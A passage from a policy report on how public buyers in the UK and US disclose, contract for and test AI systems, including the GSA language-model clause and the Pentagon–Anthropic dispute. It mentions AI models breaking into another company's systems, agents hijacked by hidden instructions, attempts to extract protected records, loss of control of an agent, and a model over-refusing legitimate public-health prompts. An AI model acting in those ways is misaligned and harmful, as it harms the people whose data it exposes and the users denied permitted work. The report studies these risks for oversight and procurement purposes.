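| Model design | Withheld as proprietary | Nobody | Nothing |
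| Accuracy | "Typically 95%+", with validation by over 230 landlords | Mobysoft | Nothing without the results behind the figure |
| Human review | Officers decide whether to act on each recommendation | Camden | Little without officers' case records |
| Bias | A plan to compare the results with tenants' protected characteristics | Camden | Whether Camden publishes the comparison |

The 95% accuracy figure may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that 96 of every 100 tenants pay as expected. Software that predicted that everyone would pay would be right 96% of the time but would find none of the four who needed help. Camden knows who paid, so it could test the software better by counting how many tenants on the list missed their next payment, and how many missed a payment without being on the list. A resident could ask for both numbers under the Freedom of Information Act.

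Camden lists "lack of knowledge on how the algorithms work" among the risks. Its first answer to that risk is that RentSense receives no data on characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. This is weak protection, since RentSense's data shows which payments are housing benefit, and people who receive housing benefit are more likely to be disabled. The planned comparison with protected characteristics is a much better safeguard, and Camden can do it without knowing anything about the model.

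The GOV.UK record now seems to be out of date. It still describes a six-month pilot, with procurement to follow if the pilot succeeds. In April 2025 Camden approved a contract with Mobysoft worth £241,894 for up to 18 months, according to Open Council Network's *Procurement Strategy and Award of Contract for a Landlord Rent Arrears System* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the council's papers.

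### How complete the register is

Few departments published transparency records at first. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, so only about six existed a year earlier. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, reported that there had been 33 in January and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It also found that old computer systems, poor data and a shortage of skilled staff were holding back the government's plans for AI.

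The number of records had risen to 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. GOV.UK's search index, on a page titled *Document type*, showed 155 in November. It had shown the same number in June, so either the register had stopped growing or the index was out of date. Ministers have also given different figures. One told Parliament in July 2025 that there were over 70 records, and another said in November that there were "over 36".

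After the committee's report, the government revised the template in May 2025 to suit language models and tools bought from vendors, and in July it began offering to help public bodies find their tools and write records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official in charge of getting departments to take part, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement "in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records.

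By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The service overstates the result when it calls it "a full picture" of how central government uses data and algorithms, because the target excluded arm's-length bodies and tools that departments adopted after March 2025. Each department also compiles its own list, so it can overlook a tool and still report that it has met the target.

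It is hard to say how many records the register should contain. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each. That suggests between 32 and 64 uses when the register had only a handful of records, though some uses, such as internal office tools, would not have needed a record. In February 2026, a minister was asked whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems and pointed to the transparency standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

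Researchers could estimate the gap by searching for in-scope tools in contract notices and freedom of information replies, then checking which ones have records. The share with records would approximate the register's coverage of tools that can be found this way. The register might cover a smaller share of tools that arrive as new features in software a department already owns, since those leave no contract notice.

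### What bidders disclose

Procurement Policy Note 017 deals with AI at an earlier stage, when companies bid for government work. The Cabinet Office first issued it in March 2024 as PPN 02/24. The current version reflects the procurement law that took effect in February 2025 but does not change the policy, according to Whittaker's *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Public Procurement*.

The note suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bid, whether they checked the result for accuracy, and whether AI is part of the service they are offering. The questions about writing the bid are for information only, so a company doesn't lose marks for using AI. If it did, the buyer may need to check more carefully that the company can do the work, for example through a site visit, a presentation or further questions.

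This is a sensible response to a real problem with written bids. Suppose a convincing bid used to take an expert company 10 days to write and an ignorant one 40. The ignorant company might not have bothered. If either can write one in two days with a language model, the buyer can no longer learn much about a company from a good bid. A site visit is still harder for the ignorant company to pass. Asking bidders whether they checked their AI's work achieves much less, because a careless bidder can easily say yes.

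The question about the service is more useful because it could reveal AI that the buyer didn't know it was buying. A buyer that learns of it before signing can ask for tests, negotiate terms and plan a transparency record. The sample tender questions in *Data ethics requirements RM6200 artificial intelligence suppliers*, written for a government purchasing agreement on AI, cover more. They include whether the product builds on an existing AI system, whether the data are sufficient and accurate, and what the supplier has done to reduce bias, though the answers would still come from the supplier itself.

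The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells officials to involve their commercial colleagues from the start and to expect the same ethical standards from AI they buy as from AI they build. It suggests that contracts require suppliers to provide the kinds of information needed for a transparency record. A council could insist on knowing the model version, but only if it put that requirement in the contract before signing.

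DSIT has also drafted a self-assessment for vendors, called AI Management Essentials, and consulted on it until January 2025. It condenses ISO 42001 and similar frameworks into questions that a small company could answer without hiring a consultant. Because vendors would assess themselves, buyers would get even weaker evidence than a certificate provides. DSIT raised the possibility of building the self-assessment into government procurement, which might prompt some small companies to list their AI systems and risks for the first time.

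### Whether buyers can judge the answers

In the National Audit Office's survey, 70% of public bodies called a lack of skills a barrier to using AI. The Public Accounts Committee heard that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. A department that can't hire data specialists will struggle to work out whether a vendor's claim of "95% accurate" is meaningful, though neither figure measures how well officials judge such claims.

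In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, examined the guidance available to councils. It found many overlapping documents that didn't clearly explain how to put terms such as fairness and public benefit into practice, so an official could read them all and still not know what to ask a vendor for. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) complains more broadly that the AI systems government buys get too little scrutiny. The group campaigns for regulation, but Camden's record supports its complaint. Camden was unusually open and had a detailed privacy assessment and a plan to test for bias, yet it couldn't find out which version of the model it was using.

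One remedy is to have specialists do the judging. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, September 2025) set out a plan to develop a market in independent checks on AI. It proposed an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to work out a code of ethics for AI auditors, the skills they need and the information vendors should give them. The roadmap favoured certifying auditors before certifying AI products, partly because standards for the products are immature.

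Certifying auditors would help a small council avoid hiring an incompetent auditor, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest when the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The consortium launched in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, and a new government may have other priorities. But the transparency standard became mandatory under a Conservative government and survived the change to a Labour one.

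### When the vendor changes the model

Residents can read about a tool in a public record, usually after a public body has bought it, but they may never see the contract clauses that bind the vendor. The difference between public disclosure and a binding contract matters most when the product changes after the sale.

A council's rent software might list 400 tenants a week for officers to contact. If the vendor installed a new model that mistook late housing benefit payments for missed rent, the list might grow to 500, and officers would spend part of each week chasing 100 people who had done nothing wrong.

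The council's transparency record would do little to prevent this. Official guidance recommends that teams review their records every few months, but the council can't update the record for a change it hasn't noticed. If the record gives the model version as "unknown", as Camden's does, the new model doesn't make it inaccurate.

The record could still help afterwards. A tenant who got a threatening call might learn from the record that software had suggested her name, and ask the council how often the software is wrong. A journalist could ask the same question of every council with a record for that product. Without the records, they might not know that the councils used the software.

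If the contract required 30 days' notice of a new model, the council could run both versions on last year's payments, find the extra 100 names and refuse the update before it did harm. A clause requiring only "appropriate" accuracy, like the European clause whose annex was left blank, would help much less. Even the notice clause fails if the vendor gives no notice and nobody at the council is checking the length of the list.

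The council also has to persuade the vendor to accept the clause. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that powerful AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. A buyer that is important enough to the vendor can insist on a contract that puts some of the liability back on the vendor. A public record can't shift liability, but a vendor may be more careful if the record names it alongside its product's failures.

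The public record and the contract clause requiring notice of changes work better together. The contract could require the vendor to send new entries for the record with each notice. This would add little work, since a whole record takes only a few hours to write. It would also help residents notice if the council stopped enforcing the clause.

A public body can more easily keep its record accurate when it chooses the model itself. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about public services. GDS tested OpenAI's models in earlier versions and had switched to Anthropic's Claude by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). A vendor could not have made that switch without GDS's knowledge, and DSIT's public record for the chatbot lists Anthropic as the model's supplier.

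If every record named the developer of the underlying model, outsiders could count how many public services depend on each developer. The guidance encourages this, saying officials should "ideally" describe each company in the supply chain. But the risks it suggests they consider mostly concern the data, the tool's performance and how the public body uses the tool, so the records have much the same gap on catastrophic risk as the FactSheet.

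## The US federal contract clause for language models

Camden Council couldn't get a vendor to say which version of a model it was using. The US federal government has much more bargaining power. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from, and in autumn 2026 it began adding a clause on large language models. GSA's contracting officers have had to use the clause since 19 October, whereas the European model contract clauses are optional for buyers.

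### The memos behind the clause

The clause builds on two memos from the White House budget office, OMB. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI. It directs all agencies to adopt requirements similar to GSA's, according to the law firm Bradley (2026). M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order against "woke AI". This memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets out two principles. Language models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas".

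M-26-04 also requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report bad output, and a model card (a developer's summary of how it trained and tested a model). The card should include "identified risks and mitigations" and benchmark scores, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Agencies may ask for more about training, evaluations and third-party changes, ExecutiveGov reports. The memo expires in December 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

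### Three versions

GSA published drafts of the clause on 6 March and 17 June 2026, then issued the clause in late September. It used a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formally changing them. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

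| Subject | March draft | June draft | Text in force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI that a contractor provides or uses under the contract | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors or where incidental | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools |
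| Government data | The government owns inputs and outputs, and vendors can't train other models on them | Same, but contractors keep their own earlier material | Also protects records that reveal how the government works |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts to ensure" truthful and neutral AI | "Ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers factual |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every company behind the AI | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
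| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Liability for the cost of removing the AI | Uncapped, if the government ends the contract over biased AI | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order after termination for cause |

The March column comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column comes mainly from *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final column draws on *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

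### What the comments changed

According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, GSA released the March draft soon after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over military use. The draft gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies", though it expressly did not require anyone to retrain a model.

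That last assurance may not have helped much. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out that developers build safety mechanisms into models during training, so they are hard to remove without changing how the model works. If a government chemist had asked about nerve agents for a lawful reason and the model had refused, the vendor might have been in breach of the contract. Yet the same draft required vendors to notify the government of changes that weakened guardrails, the limits a developer or vendor puts on what a model will do.

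In June, GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted a phased start and less paperwork.

The June draft was stricter on neutrality, however, because it required contractors to "ensure" that their AI followed the two principles, rather than make "commercial efforts to ensure" it, as in March. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells software that can run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

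The companies were right about this term, though they stood to gain from weaker ones. People disagree about which answers are neutral, and a vendor that builds on another company's model has limited control over its answers. Careless vendors would therefore accept the duty more readily than careful ones, which was also the flaw in the European clause on training data.

The final text requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions with accuracy and objectivity. A contractor can honestly promise that, but the government will find a breach harder to prove, since a false answer doesn't show that the contractor failed to make reasonable efforts.

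Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Agencies can still request documents about how a vendor tests for compliance with the principles, and can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor.

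Comments also changed who has to follow the clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with every term. Nvidia, which publishes models that anyone can download, told GSA in the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed, and the final terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors.

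Nvidia's argument makes sense for privacy, because a developer that never receives a government record can't leak it. It makes less sense for safety, because guardrails depend heavily on how the developer trained the model. If the 200-person company downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer handles no government data and has no duties under the clause, so the company has to find any weakness in the guardrails on its own.

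### Tests the government can run

The final clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can run its own benchmarks on the system in the form its staff use, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the necessary tools, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

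This could be much better evidence than a certificate, because the vendor doesn't choose or pay the tester and may not be able to prepare for the questions. The March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, and the June draft required the government to reveal them only if it used biased output to justify action against a vendor.

The right to test will do little if agencies don't use it. The clause took effect less than two months ago, so it is too early to know how often they will. Agencies would need staff who can write a good benchmark and keep running it. Those that buy the same product could share this work, though many would still need tests for their own uses.

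Agencies could also interpret "safety" differently. One might check whether a chatbot gives veterans dangerous medical advice, while another might check only whether it swears. The phrase "other factors" is broad enough to cover testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but the clause doesn't require such a test. As with AIUC-1, passing a test would show little about the underlying model if the vendor had added a filter.

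### A vendor swaps the model

Suppose the 200-person company sells its tool, which helps staff answer questions about veterans' records, under a $2 million order. On 1 March, the company switches to a cheaper model. The old model blocked 98% of attempts to make it reveal a record that the user had no right to see, while the new one blocks 90%.

The company must report a change that materially weakens guardrails, increases bias, or reduces the accuracy or truthfulness of answers. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the company evaluated it, and any negative effects found. A rise in leaks from 2% to 10% of attempts is almost certainly material. If leaks rose only to 3%, the company could argue that the difference was too small to report, because the clause sets no threshold.

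The company has seven days to report the problem, counted from when it identifies the problem, not from when it switches models. If it tests the new model on 20 March, it must report by 27 March, and by then staff may have used the weaker model for 26 days. If it never tests the new model, it may never identify the problem and so never have to report it. A vendor that tests carefully therefore has more to report than one that doesn't test. GSA could fix this by requiring vendors to run an agreed test before every change and send in the result, whether good or bad.

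The clause gives the agency a chance to test the new model before it loses access to the old one. A contractor that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to provide access to both for at least 30 days for a major version change, or 15 days for a minor one. The June draft also required 30 days' notice before any planned replacement, and an agency should make sure its own contract has a similar requirement.

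The contractor has less control when the developer retires the model. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that passed on the notice at the deadline, 7 October, would have left its agency 54 days to test a replacement. Zava points out that an agency with no tests of its own would gain little from that time.

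If the company reports nothing, several people could still discover the swap:

- Agency staff might see a record they shouldn't, but they might treat it as an isolated error.
- An agency official could find the new model's name in the system's logs. The clause entitles the agency to a summary of which model handled each step, if the system records it.
- A government tester who had run 200 trick requests against the old model and repeated them on the new one would expect about 20 leaks instead of 4. That difference is too large to blame on chance.
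- An employee of the company could tell the agency.

The test works only if the agency ran it before the swap or knows how the old model performed. It also needs nearly 4,000 requests on each model to reliably detect a fall from 98% to 97%.

Once the agency finds out, it can suspend the tool immediately. It could keep the tool suspended until the company restored the old model or improved the new one. The final text lets the government suspend a tool at any time, whereas the drafts allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Contractors must also notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, so the company may have to report itself.

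If the agency instead terminates the order for cause, the company owes decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000. If removing the tool and moving the records elsewhere costs $700,000, the agency pays the remaining $200,000. Suspension may therefore be the more useful threat, as long as the agency can do without the tool for a while.

Whether these penalties make the company report depends mostly on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an honest report carries a 20% chance of losing the $2 million order, for an expected cost of $400,000. If the company stays silent and gets caught, it loses the order and pays another $500,000. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is more than 16%. Regular government testing could easily raise the chance of catching a fault this large above 16%. Without testing, the agency would depend on an alert employee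 or an honest vendor to reveal the fault.

### What the clause leaves out

The clause doesn't require tests of dangerous capabilities, and vendors don't have to supply the developer's safety framework or say whether the developer has followed it. An agency might receive some of this information anyway. Under M-26-04, agencies ask for a model card covering identified risks, and developers of the most capable models often include dangerous-capability results in theirs. But a card that covers only wrong answers and offensive language would satisfy the request. The March draft called only for "existing" commercial documents, which a developer could provide without running any new tests.

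The drafts also omit incident history. Both required contractors to report security incidents to the government within 72 hours, but only those discovered during the contract. A bidder would not have to disclose a developer's earlier incidents with other customers or outsiders, such as the one in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. This gap would be one of the easiest to fill, because a vendor can list known incidents without running any tests, and officials can check the list against news reports.

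GSA might reasonably leave dangerous capabilities to specialists elsewhere in the government, but their reviews wouldn't currently cover products built on downloadable models. White House officials said in August that the government would review closed models for security risks but not open ones, at least for now, according to The New York Times. An agency that buys a product built on an open model could use its right to test for "safety", but few agencies that process veterans' records or tax forms have staff who know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

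The Biden administration's October 2024 memo, M-24-18, put more emphasis on testing than M-26-04 does. It advised agencies buying generative AI to seek evidence of testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. M-26-04 makes benchmark scores part of the minimum and further information about evaluations optional. A vendor could meet that minimum with scores for coding and general knowledge, which wouldn't show the agency how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. But M-24-18 probably changed few contracts, because M-25-22 replaced it after six months.

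## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

By June 2026, GSA had dropped its demand to use vendors' AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made a similar demand of Anthropic and imposed sanctions when the company refused. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin separates the facts both sides accept from those they dispute.

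### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits don't seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

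That autumn, the two sides began discussing a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

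On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

### Who should set the limits

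Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel, phone and purchase records on millions of people but have enough analysts to study only a few hundred. A language model could write a profile of every person, and each step might be legal. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it switch to another vendor.

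The department holds that the law and elected leaders should limit what the military does, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's restrictions would not have blocked anything the department planned to do, but they would have given a company some say over what counted as a violation.

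Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its use restrictions. He argued that officers using Claude to help stop a missile attack would have little time to wait for someone in San Francisco to decide whether this was autonomous warfare. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system.

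Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. News reports linked the operation to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the department imposed any sanctions, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

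The department is right that nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and they could also loosen their usage policy whenever they liked. That is a reason for Congress to set the limits. Where Congress hasn't acted, "all lawful uses" offers little protection. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, also conclude that the country needs to renovate its democratic structures rather than look for a more ethical AI company.

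### The sanctions and the lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. He based it on a four-page memo that Michael had written on 2 March, after both announcements. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

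These sanctions went far beyond declining to buy from Anthropic. Losing the department as a customer would have cost the company at most the $200 million agreement and any later contracts. Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of that agreement. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, but the government submitted no evidence to dispute it.

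Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on defence procurement | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
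| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Effect | Struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin was unconvinced, because the department tests each new version before using it and had no evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage.

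The appeals court took the risk from new versions more seriously. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new model, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also worried that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

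On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies may use it.

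### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised the concerns it did. Hours after the break, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude. The blog essay *All Lawful Use* reports that Altman said he had received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that there were doubts about their strength. The blogger thezvi writes in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI seems to have accepted wording Anthropic had rejected as meaningless, and that OpenAI appears to believe anything crossing its red lines is already illegal.

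A contract can forbid mass surveillance outright or forbid only surveillance that breaks the law. The two clauses may have the same effect today, but only the outright ban would still forbid mass surveillance if Congress or the department relaxed its rules to allow it. It is unclear from either blog which kind OpenAI obtained. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, but he runs OpenAI's main competitor, which had just lost the work to OpenAI.

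### Use restrictions, safeguards and research

The dispute began over a use restriction, which is a promise by the customer. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that promise and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If officers had broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

Safeguards in the model can stop even a user who hasn't agreed to any restrictions. Anthropic trains Claude to behave well, and the commercial version also has filters that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The version for national security customers only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025, safeguards led the commercial model to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court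 record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result.

Safeguards became more important in the lawsuits once the government argued that Anthropic could put its own moral views into future models. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other developers, since they all shape their models through training. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain military requests now has some reason to fear a designation, even if it is open about the refusals. It could avoid the problem by training a separate model for the military, without changing the safeguards in its commercial products.

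Anthropic could have signed the department's terms and continued all its research on catastrophic risk, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, which wasn't in dispute. Amodei linked the two restrictions to a danger of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", though, which many people would call catastrophic. But a clause in one company's contract does little to prevent that if the government can buy a similar model from a rival.

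### What the case shows about buyers

The Pentagon treated Anthropic's use restrictions as a defect, although Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. The dispute is a counterexample to a common assumption among people who hope procurement will make AI safer, which is that buyers reward safety commitments. But the restrictions limited what the department itself could do, so it had a reason to dislike them that most customers don't share. A hospital buying a note-taking assistant gives up nothing when the developer bans autonomous weapons. The case is good evidence that buyers resist commitments that limit their own actions, but weak evidence about commitments that would make a product more accurate or harder for criminals to misuse.

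For other buyers, Anthropic's refusal is also much better evidence than a published usage policy that the company means what it says about these two uses. It was a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a company that cared little about its restrictions would have dropped them rather than risk billions. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic expected the publicity to win customers elsewhere, and Michael did accuse the company of using the negotiations for public relations. Either way, the refusal gives a hospital almost no evidence about whether Claude will record the right dose.

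### Whether other customers left

In the weeks after the announcements, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about being associated with it. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's statements to the court, but the government didn't dispute it. Trade associations for contractors also described similar disruption.

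These customers were mostly afraid of the government, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they judged the restrictions. The sanctions still affect the advice contractors get. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

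The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown, citing news reports from April and June. Lin gave this little weight because a preliminary injunction had suspended the sanctions on 26 March. The growth also doesn't show that customers admired the refusal, since better models would have attracted them anyway. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began deploying it that month.

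Researchers with data on companies' software spending could separate these effects fairly well. Companies with and without defence contracts had access to the same models, so a difference in how many dropped Claude after 27 February would mostly reflect the sanctions. If 20% of defence contractors and 5% of similar companies without defence contracts dropped it, the sanctions would explain about 15 percentage points. Researchers could test whether the refusal attracted customers by looking at companies with no government work in the first days after the break, before new models complicated the comparison.

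### Controls that don't depend on buying

The government also used other powers that year to influence which models anyone could use. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

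These measures suit severe risks much better than terms of purchase do, because a buyer that refuses a dangerous model leaves everyone else free to use it. The Commerce Department wasn't a customer, but it cut off all users' access to two models for 19 days. A developer also can't avoid such an order by finding a less demanding buyer.

The government wanted fewer limits on Claude in February and more control over Anthropic's models in June. Both demands fit its view that public officials, not developers, should decide how much risk to accept. But officials can use that power badly, and outsiders can't easily check how they use it. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework, so buyers can't treat a model's release as evidence that it passed any particular test.

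## Do buyers' concerns lead to work on catastrophic risk?

Few buyers ask about catastrophic risk, but the work developers do to meet buyers' other demands might reduce it anyway. Any such reduction is called spillover. If spillover is large, a hospital that cares only about its patients' records is also helping to prevent disasters elsewhere.

### What each concern pays for

| Buyer's concern | Work it pays for | Catastrophic scenario the work touches | Where the overlap ends |
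|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Isolating each customer's data, and stopping agents from obeying malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages | An attacker hijacks an agent that controls important systems | The attacker is a customer and has no need to hijack anything |
| Reliability | Fewer false answers and unintended actions | A developer loses control of a capable agent | The fault never shows up in customers' work |
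| Brand risk | Refusals and content filters | Someone gets help making a weapon | The dangerous answer embarrasses nobody |

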